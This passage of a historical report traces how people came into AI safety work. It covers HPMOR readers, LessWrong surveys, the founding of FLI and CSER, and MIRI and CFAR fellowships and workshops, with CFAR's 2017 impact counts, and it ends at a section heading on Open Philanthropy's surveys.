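Kidd's range is wide because he did not say which year he read the book. He cannot have read it before 2010, when the first chapters appeared, and he must have left school several years before he was a doctoral student.

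Turner moved into AI safety the most quickly after reading the novel, and he was also the oldest when he read it. As a graduate, he could turn his studies towards AI safety almost as soon as he wanted to, while an equally motivated schoolboy would have had to wait. But he also read the novel at a better time, after *Superintelligence* had been published. When Nanda and Kidd read it, there was much less for an interested reader to do next.

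Something other than the fan fiction led all three to work on AI. For Turner it was another book, for Nanda mostly advice and experience, and for Kidd a mixture of reading and people.

### How many readers came this way?

LessWrong's surveys give a rough idea of how many people the novel brought to the site. Respondents chose how they had first arrived:

| | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
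| Number of responses | 1,090 | 1,195 | 1,636 |
| There since Overcoming Bias | 27.7% | 22.4% | 17.4% |
| Link on another blog | 23.8% | 23.5% | 22.8% |
| HPMOR | 18.0% | 22.1% | 24.4% |
| A friend | 11.1% | 12.4% | 14.7% |

By 2013 HPMOR was the most common answer, given by 400 people. Its share rose partly because the old Overcoming Bias readers made up less of the total. Excluding those readers, HPMOR's share still grew from about 25% in 2011 to 30% in 2013.

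Far more people had read the novel than had arrived because of it. In both 2012 and 2013, over 70% of respondents had at least started it. Someone like Soares, who had come across both the old blog and the novel, could truthfully have named either one.

People who came through the novel also differed from other readers. One reader analysed the 2012 data and found that they were 24.5 years old on average, against 28.7 for everyone else, and that 52% were students, against 37%. They earned less karma, the site's score for contributions, and the analyst wasn't sure they were contributing much yet. On four questions testing for common errors of reasoning, they got 64% right, about the same as the remaining readers (66%) but less than Overcoming Bias veterans (74%).

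In 2012 it was too early to tell whether many of them would become researchers. Nanda, who came in through the novel, didn't become one until about 2020. But the surveys only counted visitors to a website, and nobody followed the 400 people from 2013 to find out how many went into AI safety.

### "One-shotted"

In a September 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, recalled that he and many others had once gently suggested to Yudkowsky that fan fiction might not be the best use of his time. Alexander now thought they had been spectacularly wrong. He wrote that hundreds of thousands of people had read HPMOR, and that it had "basically one-shotted a substantial percent of the world's smartest STEM undergrads". In video games, to one-shot an opponent is to defeat them with a single blow.

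Alexander's account is friendly to MIRI, though he is not a follower. In the same review, also published as Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Book Review* (2025), he counted himself among people who are uncertain about AI and look for gradual improvements, a position he said MIRI finds pathetic.

His evidence was that he kept meeting bright MIT students who worked on AI safety. In public they said their interest had something to do with their advisers, but in private they admitted that it came from the fan fiction. If this is common, published accounts understate the novel's influence. Nanda, Kidd and Turner all named the novel openly, but established researchers may have less to lose by doing so than students do.

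However, the novel alone didn't bring any of the three into AI safety. Each needed several further pushes, and Kidd spent years on other dangers first. Alexander might reply that they started too early. A student who finishes the novel today can join a campus AI safety group the same week and apply for a fellowship the next summer, so the novel may now seem to be enough by itself. That is plausible, but the groups and fellowships would then be part of the explanation.

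Alexander's claim about a substantial percentage of the smartest undergraduates is harder to test, because he gave no figures for either group. A 2023 career survey offers a loose check. In it, 37 of the 329 respondents listed Yudkowsky's writing among their top four influences, though the answers did not separate the novel from the essays. Alexander also estimated that HPMOR had brought Yudkowsky free labour worth a few billion dollars at the salaries AI companies now pay. At $10 million per person per year, $3 billion would pay 30 people for a decade. A few dozen recruits is not an absurd number, and the estimate is so large almost entirely because of the salaries.

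A novel can matter a great deal to a small field while changing very few readers' careers. Suppose a quarter of the thousand or so people working full time on AI safety in 2025 had come through HPMOR. HPMOR has hundreds of thousands of readers, so that would be only about one reader in a thousand.

### Giving the book away

If one reader in a thousand becomes a researcher, it makes sense to look for readers who are more likely to become one. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants with money from effective altruist donors, recommended paying for copies of HPMOR for mathematics olympiad winners. The reasoning resembled the case for SPARC.

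Alexander probably had this episode in mind when he explained why he had turned down a proposal to hand out copies to students in Bangalore. He wrote that a surprising number of people entered the community through the novel, and that someone had calculated that distributing it was extremely cost-effective. But the last time anyone tried, he said, many people were angry that charity money was being spent on fan fiction, and he hates it when people get angry at him. He suggested that someone else could pay for the copies, and that he might reimburse them if evidence later showed that handing them out had worked.

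It would be difficult to learn whether the gift made a difference just by asking the recipients, because Olympiad medallists are unusually likely to find HPMOR by themselves, and to end up in AI whether they read it or not. Even if ten of them became alignment researchers, they might have done so without the gift. A donor could learn more by choosing at random which medallists receive a copy and comparing the two groups ten years later. This would cost little beyond the books, but there are so few medallists that the answer might still be unclear.

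Turner thought a printed set was a good present for a brother, but too expensive and probably too strange for people he knew less well.

### Readers who went elsewhere

Sonia Joseph read HPMOR at 14, the same age as Nanda, and later spoke critically of the rationalist community. Neither could have learned much from the novel about the people they would meet there. This may have mattered more for girls and women. In the 2011 survey, HPMOR was the most common way women had found LessWrong (33%, compared with 17% of men), and 89% of respondents were male.

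Other readers are notorious. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* reports that the novel inspired Caroline Ellison, who ran the trading firm at the centre of Sam Bankman-Fried's collapsed cryptocurrency business. It also names an activist called Ziz, and describes accusations that Ziz's group led to a string of murders and suicides. "Inspired" is vague in both cases. Both women read many other things and knew many other people, so the reasons to doubt that HPMOR alone made Nanda a researcher are also reasons to doubt that it caused a fraud or a killing.

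## How did meetups and personal meetings turn readers into founders?

Soares could study logic alone in the evenings, but an organisation needs money, colleagues and public supporters. Jaan Tallinn and Victoria Krakovna both began as readers or workshop guests, and in 2014 they helped found the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston-area nonprofit that works to reduce existential risk. Filan (2025), introducing another of its founders, called FLI one of the oldest and most prominent organisations in its field. It is best known for asking AI companies, in a 2023 open letter, to pause work on their most advanced systems for six months.

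### Jaan Tallinn

Tallinn is an Estonian programmer and one of the engineers who founded Skype, the internet calling service. In 2007 or 2008, while he was still there and wondering what to do next, he came across Yudkowsky's essays on Overcoming Bias. In April 2026 he told the physicist and podcaster Hsu that the essays were awkward to read because they alternated with Hanson's posts, had long comment threads, and were full of cryptic links. Tallinn wrote software that put the essays in chronological order, noted beside each link whether it was worth following, and cut off each discussion where Yudkowsky stopped replying.

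He decided that Yudkowsky "can write faster than I can read" and emailed him out of the blue. They met in 2009. He told Hsu that after the meeting he was "sold" and knew he had to do something.

At a conference in 2018, Tallinn said he had been persuaded by the idea of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves itself. Soares later came across the same idea in the Sequences. The mathematician I. J. Good had proposed it in 1965, but Tallinn learned it from reading Yudkowsky, who he thought explained it very clearly. Tallinn tested arguments much as he tested programs, by looking for a bug. If he couldn't find one, he gave the conclusion some probability, even if it came from "weird people at the Singularity Institute".

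It is harder to tell what the meeting added, because Tallinn went straight from mentioning it to saying that he was convinced. He had designed his software around the exchanges in which Yudkowsky answered objections, so he may well have wanted to raise some of his own. Nobody could test an argument about machines that did not exist by running it like a program, and questioning its author was probably the next best thing. But Tallinn had been reading for a year or more by then and may have needed little more persuading.

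Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, reports instead that Tallinn first became concerned through his early investment in the AI company DeepMind. The dates make this unlikely. Tallinn believes he has known Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, since about 2011. But the moderator of the 2018 session remembered meeting Tallinn in about 2010, around a Singularity Summit talk, when he was already giving his time to anyone with an interesting idea about AI, whatever their credentials. The investment may have deepened a concern he already had.

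By 2018, Tallinn had funded between ten and twenty organisations and projects over about a decade. He gave seed money to people who seemed capable and wanted to reduce existential risk, then gave more if they stayed and became productive. Kahn names MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute among the recipients. Tallinn also had a reputation outside the community, and the next organisation he helped to found depended on that reputation.

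### A taxi in Copenhagen

In the summer of 2011 the philosopher Huw Price shared a taxi with Tallinn in Copenhagen. Price (2013), in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, recalled that Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer. Price might have dismissed this if the driver had said it, but Tallinn had spent his career working with computers. Price later took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity College, Cambridge, where colleagues queued to shake his hand and thank him for keeping them in touch with their grandchildren.

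In 2012 Price, Tallinn and the astronomer Martin Rees founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. The Berggruen Institute's short biography *Huw Price* also traces Price's interest in the subject to this chance encounter.

According to Tallinn, Price had heard the arguments many times before, but began to take them seriously because someone with a reputation for being practical about software did. If that is right, hearing the arguments was not enough to move Price until he met Tallinn.

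Building Skype is some evidence that Tallinn can spot faulty reasoning, but very little evidence about whether advanced AI will be dangerous, so his endorsement doesn't make the argument any stronger. He openly said that he attached his name to arguments he believed were true, for the benefit of people who would not otherwise take them seriously. This would have worked just as well for a mistaken argument, so a great deal depended on how carefully he had checked for errors.

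Price would also be missing from any count of people who entered through LessWrong, because he came through one of Yudkowsky's readers, about two years after the meeting that had convinced that reader.

### Victoria Krakovna

Tallinn remembers only one meeting as important. Krakovna spent about two years around the community before she helped found anything related to AI, and she wrote about much of that time as it happened.

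Krakovna won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In an essay from late 2013, she looked back on the Canadian mathematics camps of her school years as a golden age, when people cared enough about problems to keep discussing them over card games in the evening. She lost this when she left school, and at university she often worked through tasks that others had set without knowing what she wanted to do.

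She found it again at one of the week-long rationality minicamps that preceded CFAR, probably in 2011 or 2012. The minicamp reminded her of mathematics camp, except that "the people were adults and the problems were real". Afterwards the participants went home to different parts of the country. They kept in touch by Skype for a year or so, but the calls were too infrequent to have much effect, and she slipped back into old habits.

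The minicamp had made her want that kind of company, so she began going every few weeks to the LessWrong meetup in Boston, where she was a graduate student. She wrote that seeing the same people regularly helped with "reconciling my usual worldview with rationalist memes". A reader who is half convinced by a strange idea can close the page and forget it, as Soares did three times, but forgetting is harder when the people who hold the idea expect to see the reader again next month.

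In 2012 Krakovna visited a shared rationalist house in New York and was "ridiculously envious" of people who saw each other every day. At a meetup, she suggested starting a similar house in Boston, and several people signed up. The next summer they found a seven-bedroom flat in Somerville, named it Citadel and moved in at the beginning of September 2013. Krakovna started weekly sessions on goals and habits, to which the housemates later added a shared dinner. They gave each other shiny gems as rewards for helping out or trying something new.

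Citadel also hosted meetups and had a guest room for visitors from other cities. Krakovna credited the house with getting her to write regularly, give presentations at meetups and stop being a "lurker" who read LessWrong without posting. She warned that she was overexcited about the house and that its long-term effects were not yet known.

Almost none of this was about AI. One of the Boston meetups she advertised on LessWrong was about comfort zones, and another was about sleeping in several short stretches a day. In an undated comment, she gave herself as an example of someone who was welcome in the group despite caring much less about friendly AI than about building rationality skills. She probably wrote this before she co-founded FLI, since it would be an odd thing for a founder to say.

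Yet the Future of Life Institute (FLI) launched in May 2014, less than nine months after Krakovna moved into Citadel. In a later FLI interview, *Victoria Krakovna*, she said that during graduate school she got involved in the rationality community and "became convinced of the importance of the long ...", which led her to co-found FLI. She didn't name any essay, conversation or person that convinced her. The two accounts are compatible, but neither explains what changed her mind.

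It is hard to tell whether Krakovna absorbed LessWrong's case for AI safety from reading the site or from the people she lived with, who knew it well. We know more about what those people gave her in practical terms. By the end of 2013 she had persuaded a group of acquaintances to rent a home together and was running regular events there, which was decent preparation for starting a volunteer organisation.

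### Five founders

CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) lists Tallinn as one of FLI's five founding members. The others were Krakovna, Meia Chita-Tegmark and two physicists, Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark, who led it. The founders wanted a hub on the American east coast for people concerned about existential risk. MIRI was concentrating on technical research and had said it would leave public outreach to others. FLI's founders thought they were well placed to do that outreach, with Harvard and MIT nearby.

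Each founder had different contacts. Tallinn and another donor, Matt Wage, provided the first money. Tegmark already knew the actors Morgan Freeman and Alan Alda, who joined an advisory board that also included the physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. Alda chaired the launch, a panel discussion at MIT whose panelists included Tallinn, the geneticist George Church and the Nobel prizewinning physicist Frank Wilczek.

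The local rationalists mainly provided labour. FLI had no paid staff at first. Scientists, researchers and rationalists from the area met to brainstorm, and smaller groups worked on projects such as improving Wikipedia's coverage of existential risk. One plan was to bring AI researchers together to develop safety guidelines. In her announcement, which LessWrong's *Future of Life Institute* dates to 14 June 2014, Krakovna asked readers near Boston to get in touch. Anyone who had been to a LessWrong meetup was already familiar with regular volunteer gatherings that drew new people from a blog.

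Still, the Boston meetups account for only one of FLI's five founders and some of its volunteers, so it would be an exaggeration to call FLI their product. Tegmark seems to have arrived by another route. A commenter who was at MIRI when he and Chita-Tegmark visited, during the tour for his book *Our Mathematical Universe*, recalled that he was thinking of spending more time on existential risk and asked how he could help. The commenter remembered only that the answer was more modest than asking him to launch a new organisation at MIT. A personal visit may therefore have mattered for him too, although he was already interested when he made it. Krakovna doesn't explain in her accounts how she met him or the other founders.

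Organising FLI's events introduced Krakovna to AI researchers and kept her up to date with their progress, and she says this moved her doctoral research at Harvard towards machine learning. Her thesis was about building models whose workings people can interpret. When she finished it, she joined DeepMind's safety team. An FLI profile lists her as a safety researcher at DeepMind and a member of FLI's board. Unlike Soares, who studied for months before MIRI gave him a role, Krakovna took on a role first, and the contacts it brought her helped her become a safety researcher.

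### The drawback of a small circle

Some readers of the announcement were less impressed. One said that four organisations now worked on existential risk, all with fairly strong connections to each other, and thought there should be some debate among them. Krakovna asked what the reader expected them to disagree about. The reader replied that intelligent people who looked at AI risk for themselves were unlikely to reach exactly MIRI's conclusions and asked whether FLI would work with people who disagreed with MIRI on important points.

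The reader had reason to worry. The four organisations were FLI, CSER, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, and Tallinn had helped found two of them and gave money to the other two. People who join a field because they trust someone in it may also adopt that person's mistakes, and when four organisations agree, they can seem to have reached their views independently.

Tallinn's views did broaden, however. By 2018 he gave some weight to a different danger, in which AI systems don't understand themselves well enough to improve quickly but still become better planners than people. New people had brought new arguments into the field, and he had funded some of them, but he said he missed the days when there was "just one fairly crisp idea of what might go wrong". He still respects Yudkowsky, who brought him into the field. In 2026 he told Hsu that he had not seen Yudkowsky be completely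 wrong about anything, and added that this was unfortunate.

### Were meetups ever the first contact?

Neither founder discovered the community at a meetup. Local meetups mattered only for Krakovna, who had already been to a minicamp. Tallinn arranged a private meeting with an author he had been reading for at least a year. Two founders are too few to show whether it is rare for people to begin at a meetup and go on to lead an organisation.

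There is some reason to expect that people read LessWrong before attending meetups, since organisers advertised them on the site and most people who saw a notice were already readers. But anyone could bring a friend. LessWrong's surveys counted readers who first came to the site through a friend, but not how many of them had already been to a meetup with that friend. People who entered this way might also be less likely to leave a written account than those who arrived through a blog and were used to posting on it.

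Tallinn has since supported meeting in person. He spoke to Hsu at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley run by Oliver Habryka's team, which had earlier rebuilt LessWrong. When Habryka proposed giving the community a more permanent physical home, Tallinn thought it was a great idea.

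## What did fellowships and workshops do that reading did not?

Fellowships and research workshops let readers work on a problem alongside people who already did this for a living. They lasted from a few days to three months, and the organisers chose who came, whereas meetups lasted an evening and were open to anyone. Some readers wrote in, and others were noticed by someone at the institute. During the visit they learned whether they could do the work and whether they liked the company, and the institute saw how they thought before they had time to polish anything. In the best cases, they left with a job offer or at least a plan.

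According to MIRI, its 2016 summer programme began with a four-day CFAR retreat and a two-day course on the institute's research. Participants then spent three days working together on research topics. The last three days included forecasting practice, individual meetings with MIRI's researchers and planning for future collaboration. A diligent reader could have learned most of the course material from MIRI's papers, but could not have met the researchers by reading.

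### The visiting fellows

The earlier fellowships were much looser. When Salamon called for visiting fellows late in 2009, she asked applicants for little more than a quick email saying why they were interested, what they could do and what evidence they had of it. Beyond the basic requirements, she listed traits that would count in an applicant's favour, including "dazzling brilliance at math or philosophy", management experience, a legal background, web design, extraversion and any useful difference from the typical LessWrong reader. Nineteen people had written by the time she searched her spam folder for a missing application.

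The projects were just as varied. Fellows could write papers on decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose), improve LessWrong's wiki, make popular videos about AI risk or edit The Uncertain Future, a website where visitors entered their own probabilities for future events and saw what those probabilities implied. A software developer from Sweden spent five weeks of holiday at the house in the summer of 2009. The developer worked on that site and the website for the institute's conference, the Singularity Summit. The developer also helped with papers, read a great deal and played games. Little of this was AI safety research in today's sense, which fits what the staff told Karnofsky about wanting interesting people around.

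The developer then came back to the house to look for a programming job nearby, partly to donate some of the pay. Another participant from that summer returned as a volunteer to write academic papers. They had found talking to people immersed in the ideas educational and motivating, "much more so than following things through the internet".

Reading had put some people off. In about 2002 Yudkowsky had written a description of the programmers he wanted, so demanding that, as one commenter remembered it, the best on the planet might not be good enough. Several people who commented on Salamon's call had concluded from this description that the institute had no use for them unless they were geniuses or donors. One of them had applied that day, after hearing otherwise from people at the institute. Yudkowsky agreed that the document needed updating, and added that Salamon and her colleagues could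 work with a much wider range of people than he could.

Salamon knew of more than one brilliant person who had failed to get in touch for this reason, and told readers, "Let us be the one to say 'no'." She also wanted to talk to people rather than leave them to read because, in her experience, they made much better decisions about how to reduce existential risk when they discussed their options with others.

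### Luke Muehlhauser

Luke Muehlhauser was another reader who thought he wasn't good enough, but he was running the institute within a year of applying. He grew up an evangelical Christian, lost his faith and started Common Sense Atheism, a popular blog where he explained philosophers' papers in plain English. In *My Own Story*, a chapter of his book *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, he recalls that an interest in how people come to believe nonsense led him to LessWrong, he thinks in mid-2010.

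There he read I. J. Good's paragraph predicting that self-improving machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". It "ran me over like a train", he wrote, because it followed from things he already believed. He looked for counterarguments for a week and found none that changed his mind. He then spent a month reading almost everything Yudkowsky had written. After that he began writing for LessWrong, applied for a visiting fellowship, quit his job in Los Angeles and moved to Berkeley.

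He calls his response immediate, but the dates suggest it was slower. According to Timelines, he started as an intern in April 2011 and became executive director in November. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, recorded soon after his appointment, he said he had gone from first contact with the institute to the top job within nine months. He must therefore have first approached it between February and April 2011, after reading LessWrong for most of a year.

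He attributed at least some of the delay to his belief that he "wasn't special enough to apply even as an unpaid visiting fellow", which lasted until Louie Helm, who worked with the institute, called him on Skype and talked him into applying. Reading had changed his beliefs in about a week, but he had not learned from it that anyone would want his help. As director, he warned viewers against "the sin of underconfidence" and repeated Salamon's advice to let the institute do the refusing.

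Muehlhauser seems to have arrived just as the old fellowship was closing, though he kept the title of visiting fellow. That summer he helped organise a one-week rationality minicamp, taught at the longer boot camp and built a website to explain the intelligence explosion to academics. By August there was an appeal on LessWrong for donations to pay his salary.

Muehlhauser believes the staff made him director so quickly largely because they could see how serious he was about admitting mistakes and acting on arguments. This explanation flatters him, but it is plausible, since colleagues who share an office for seven months see many more changes of mind than blog readers do.

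Muehlhauser also acknowledged that a critic might say he had grown up believing in a cosmic mission to save souls, lost it along with his faith, and found a replacement. He replied that he didn't remember feeling that the return of Christ was imminent, but he conceded that he was drawn to "epic" things and asked readers to treat his account with some skepticism. The objection applies to residential programmes generally. The people readiest to quit a job and move after some months of reading are probably also the most easily persuaded, and they are unlikely to hear strong counterarguments in a house full of people who already believe. Muehlhauser did look for counterarguments first, but only for a week.

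He ran the institute until 2015, and Timelines credits him with making it more professional and turning it towards mathematical research. The workshop that brought in Soares took place during his tenure. In 2015 he joined Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, as a research analyst, and his subjects there extended to animal consciousness. Fifteen years after his internship, he leads the funder's grantmaking on AI governance and international policy, according to its *Luke Muehlhauser*. In July 2026 he handed the American part of that work to a colleague he had helped recruit, as the funder announced in *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026).

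### Katja Grace

Katja Grace was also a fellow, but the record of her route into the field is mostly job titles. Lifeboat Foundation's *Katja Grace* is a short biography from her time as a student at the Australian National University. It lists her as a past visiting fellow of the Singularity Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

Grace had by then written about the Great Filter, the idea that some step between dead matter and a civilisation spread across space must be very hard to get past, since nobody has seen such a civilisation. If the hard step still lies ahead, humanity's prospects are poor. Grace compared several rival rules for anthropic reasoning, which concerns what people can infer from the fact that they exist. She argued that the rules generally imply that the steps ahead, including surviving existential risks, are harder than people would otherwise think.

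Salamon's call listed anthropic inference among the fellows' projects, so Grace was working on something the institute wanted done. The biography gives no dates for either fellowship, so it is unclear whether the institute introduced her to the subject or her interest in it led her there.

Katja Grace later co-founded AI Impacts, a research project on questions such as when AI will be able to do almost everything people can, and what will happen then. Malo Bourgon (2016), in *2015 in review*, describes AI Impacts as Grace's independent project and counts 31 articles and 27 blog posts on its site in 2015. MIRI supported the work and published two of her historical studies, one on the Asilomar conference where biologists discussed the dangers of genetic engineering, and one on the physicist Leó Szilárd and nuclear weapons. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Katja Grace*, lists her as a MIRI research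 associate and reports that the Future of Life Institute recommended $49,310 for AI Impacts.

Muehlhauser's fellowship turned into a job. After Grace's fellowship, she had a looser arrangement with the institute, which helped pay for research that she directed. Her titles show that she was a fellow first and an associate later, but not that one role led to the other. On her website, she calls AI Impacts a long-running project and mentions that *Time* has named her among the 100 most influential people in AI.

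### MIRI's new researchers in 2015

MIRI hired four full-time researchers in 2015: Andrew Critch, Patrick LaVictoire (who joined in March), Jessica Taylor (August) and Scott Garrabrant (December). At least the last three had first attended a CFAR workshop or the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, and CFAR collected their accounts in *Case Studies Highlighting CFAR's Impact on Existential Risk* (2017). CFAR chose the cases to illustrate its own influence, so the accounts favor it, but they describe quite different kinds of help.

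When LaVictoire attended his workshop in 2012, he was choosing between an academic career and work as a data scientist. Ideas from the workshop helped him decide to leave academia for Silicon Valley, and attending it strengthened his ties to people around MIRI. He later attended MIRI's workshops, co-wrote a paper and was on its staff about three years later. He guessed that CFAR's existence had raised his chance of working at MIRI from about 30% to about 60%, though he didn't expect to be especially good at such estimates.

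Taylor already belonged to the rationalist community around San Francisco and planned to do machine learning research at Google, which she hoped would have some effect on AI safety. At a CFAR workshop in January 2015 she concentrated on her career, talked it over with staff and other participants, and decided on MIRI instead. One technique she used was goal factoring, which means listing what an activity is supposed to achieve and asking whether something else would achieve it better. Taylor thought she would probably have ended up at MIRI anyway, only later, and put the chance that she never would have at between 10% and 50%.

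Garrabrant was a doctoral student in mathematics at UCLA who had already made progress on some of MIRI's research problems. He had a year left and was torn between MIRI and a combinatorics postdoc. At the three-week summer fellows programme in 2015, he was among people who made MIRI seem exciting and encouraged him to "munchkin and graduate at a weird time". (To munchkin is to look for a clever way round the usual rules.) He finished his doctorate in five months. He thought that without the programme he would most likely have joined MIRI half a year later, though he might have taken the postdoc.

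The programme was one of several contacts Garrabrant had with MIRI that year. Bourgon mentions that at MIRI's first workshop of 2015 he proposed a conjecture about the lengths of proofs. He or others later revised it, and another mathematician, Sam Eisenstat, showed that both versions were false. Garrabrant also worked for MIRI as a research associate before joining full-time. By December the institute had seen him be wrong as well as right, which was useful for judging someone whose job would largely be to propose conjectures.

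He was chiefly responsible for what Soares, by then MIRI's director, considered its most important result in five years. The problem was how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. Bourgon gives two requirements. The first is that the probabilities should respect known logical relations. A computation cannot output both 3 and 7, so even before anyone runs it,

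P(it outputs 3) + P(it outputs 7) ≤ 1.

The second requirement is that they reflect observed patterns. Someone who has seen enough digits of π should expect 3s and 8s equally often, even without a proof. In 2015 MIRI's researchers found a separate algorithm for each requirement, but the two methods seemed incompatible. Garrabrant's later work, logical induction, met both requirements.

All three were already interested in the possible dangers of advanced AI before they attended a workshop, and the workshops helped them decide what to do about it and do it sooner. The same is true of Benja Fallenstein, MIRI's first major hire after it turned to technical research. She had worked with MIRI from the University of Vienna, and the institute had discussed employing her, but she found the thought of leaving her doctorate unbearable for reasons she couldn't put into words. Shortly after a CFAR workshop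 in July 2013, she went through the question with a member of its staff, identified the drawbacks and realised she could fix them. Soares believes he would have arrived at least a couple of years later if Fallenstein had not asked after him.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a logic student at Berkeley, had assumed he needed several more years of education before he could contribute. At the 2015 summer programme he realised he didn't have to wait for permission, and he became a research associate. Muehlhauser had needed similar reassurance in 2011.

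CFAR's case studies date Krakovna's first minicamp to the summer of 2011 and record that she had given AI safety little thought before then. She met Tallinn and Tegmark when they visited Citadel in the autumn of 2013. She is therefore a better example than any of MIRI's recruits of someone who became interested in AI safety after a workshop, though she attributed the change partly to conversations in Boston over the following years.

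### A camp for teenagers

SPARC is harder to assess as a way of finding researchers. Christiano and Steinhardt helped to organise it, so their careers don't show what it did for the students. Ford reported in 2014 that CFAR said it hoped students would think carefully about their effect on the world, but a gifted 17-year-old who did so might choose medicine or economics rather than AI safety. MIRI and the technology company Cisco covered the camp's costs in 2015, so MIRI evidently thought it worth supporting.

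Nanda is the best-documented student from this family of camps, and he left ESPR still expecting to go into finance. The camps' effect on students' careers is hard to judge, partly because the first SPARC students were in high school in 2012 and most would have been between 20 and 23 when CFAR carried out its main evaluation in 2017. That evaluation includes thirteen people because they had worked for CFAR, SPARC or ESPR. To the extent that the camps figure in the count, they are places where former workshop participants found useful work.

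### What CFAR and MIRI counted

Bourgon reports that MIRI's six summer workshops and summer fellows programme led directly to two job offers in 2015, one to Garrabrant and one to Mihály Bárász, who planned to join later. A year later, MIRI credited the fellows programme alone with one full-time and two part-time researchers. Both counts can be right if the part-time researchers had not received the kind of offer Bourgon was counting. If the first class was about as large as the 2016 class of 14, roughly one in five fellows went on to work for MIRI in some way, which was valuable for an organisation with six researchers.

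CFAR had a harder task, because most of its workshops taught general reasoning to people with varied plans. In *Metrics and Milestones*, part of a grant proposal, it promised to find clear measures of its work within six months, partly by tracking participants' reported changes of plan. It tried a before-and-after score in 2015, but didn't use it regularly because it was too unwieldy and too awkward to apply to people CFAR knew.

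CFAR surveyed all its alumni in May 2016 and again, with more room for written answers, in June 2017. According to its impact report (CFAR 2017), it asked whether their positive effect on the world had grown because of their contact with CFAR and, if so, what they were doing differently and how CFAR had contributed. Staff then read each answer and counted a person only if, in the staff's judgment, the person's current path was high-impact and substantially better than the old one, and CFAR had played a significant role in the change. Donors had to have given at least $5,000 more to effective charities than they otherwise would have, or to have made comparable plans.

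Of 894 alumni, 159 passed, or about 18%. CFAR sorted them by their main kind of work:

| Main kind of work | People |
|---|---|
| Donating | 32 |
| Preparing for a career in technical AI safety | 28 |
| Other careers in effective altruism | 27 |
| AI or effective altruist organisations other than MIRI and CFAR | 19 |
| Leading local groups or events | 17 |
| Working or collaborating with MIRI | 15 |
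| Working with CFAR, SPARC or ESPR | 13 |
| Other | 8 |

Only some of this is AI safety. The 15 people at MIRI and the 28 preparing for technical careers make up about 5% of alumni. Adding all 19 from the other organisations, which ranged from DeepMind to the charity evaluator GiveWell, brings the figure to 7%. But the 28 did not yet have a job in the field or a record of relevant work, and a count made in 2017 does not show how many of them later got a job.

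The true figure might also be higher. Roughly half the alumni didn't reply, and about a quarter of those who did gave so little detail that CFAR counted them as unchanged.

In July 2017, CFAR also requested interviews with 29 of its highest-impact alumni, choosing people whose paths it had plausibly affected. Two didn't respond or didn't want a profile. Even in this selected group, CFAR seemed to have made little difference to five of the remaining 27, almost one in five, and it set them aside.

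Twelve of the remaining 22 worked directly on AI safety. All twelve had known about the subject before their first workshop, and for eight it was already a major focus.

### The people the organisers chose

Those last figures point to the main weakness in any claim that workshops produce researchers. The organisers looked for people who were able and already interested, and such people are more likely than others to enter the field anyway. Most of the 22 had seemed especially promising to CFAR's staff before they arrived.

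A programme can therefore have a high success rate but a small effect. For example, a programme might invite 20 people who have been writing to MIRI about its research problems, and eight of them might later become researchers. If seven of the eight would have done so anyway, the programme has a 40% success rate but has added one researcher. An open workshop for 100 strangers would add three researchers with a 3% success rate if none of those three would otherwise have considered becoming one.

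This makes CFAR's comparison of programmes hard to interpret. Staff scored the size of each person's increase in impact from 0.1 to 10, and found that AI-focused programmes such as MIRI's summer fellowship did about 3.3 times as well per participant as ordinary workshops. That figure is the average of 3.7, which gives every programme a person attended full credit for that person's increase, and 2.9, which credits only the first programme. The AI-focused programmes may have taught more relevant things or started with more suitable people, and probably both are true.

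CFAR warned that the features which predicted success did not necessarily cause it, since people who are especially keen on the community may both attend more events and achieve more. Its main safeguard was to count a change only if CFAR had played a significant part in it, so someone who was always going to join MIRI, and said so, would not have counted.

That safeguard works only if people know what they would otherwise have done, and grateful participants might exaggerate CFAR's influence. In the interviews, CFAR tried to make exaggeration less tempting by asking what "counterfactual you" would be doing in a world without CFAR. Someone answering out of politeness or pride would say that this other self was doing valuable things too, which gives CFAR less credit. CFAR also asked about other influences. These were sensible questions, but the staff who ran the workshops also judged the answers,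 and outsiders couldn't check those judgments because CFAR kept the profiles private to protect personal details.

The interviews could also have missed harm. CFAR acknowledged that its influence might have led some people to give up more useful work, and a study of its most successful alumni would leave those people out.

Soares thought that MIRI was so short of suitable people between 2013 and 2016 that, if one of its researchers had not joined, it would most likely have had a smaller team instead of hiring someone else. If he was right, bringing Garrabrant in six months early gained MIRI six months of research that nobody else would have done. This addresses the worry that recruits merely displaced other candidates, but not the worry that they would have joined anyway, which Garrabrant and Taylor both thought was probably true of them.

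An employer, though, also benefits from a programme that helps it choose whom to hire. MIRI described its summer programmes as useful for identifying future staff, but said their main purpose was to develop participants' skills. If MIRI could find one researcher like Garrabrant among a dozen or so mathematicians in three weeks, the programme would be worth running even if it taught him nothing. A donor who wants to enlarge the whole field has to apply a stricter standard, because moving a researcher from one safety organisation to another doesn't increase the number of people in the field.

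The best available check would be to follow applicants who narrowly missed a place and compare them with those who narrowly got one. A single class of 14 would be too small to show much, so the organisers would have had to pool applicants from several years. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit by an evaluation specialist from outside the field, covers 17 current programmes, including MATS, which Kidd leads. None of them publishes a comparison group or any follow-up of rejected applicants.

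Coefficient Giving took another approach in 2020 and 2023, surveying people already in the field about what brought them there. The surveys, described in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, allowed respondents to weigh CFAR against other influences.

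## Which channels produced the most lasting contributors?

Nobody has counted lasting contributors by channel. The nearest substitutes are the two surveys that Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, ran in 2020 and 2023. Its staff asked people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had shaped their careers.

### Who answered in 2020

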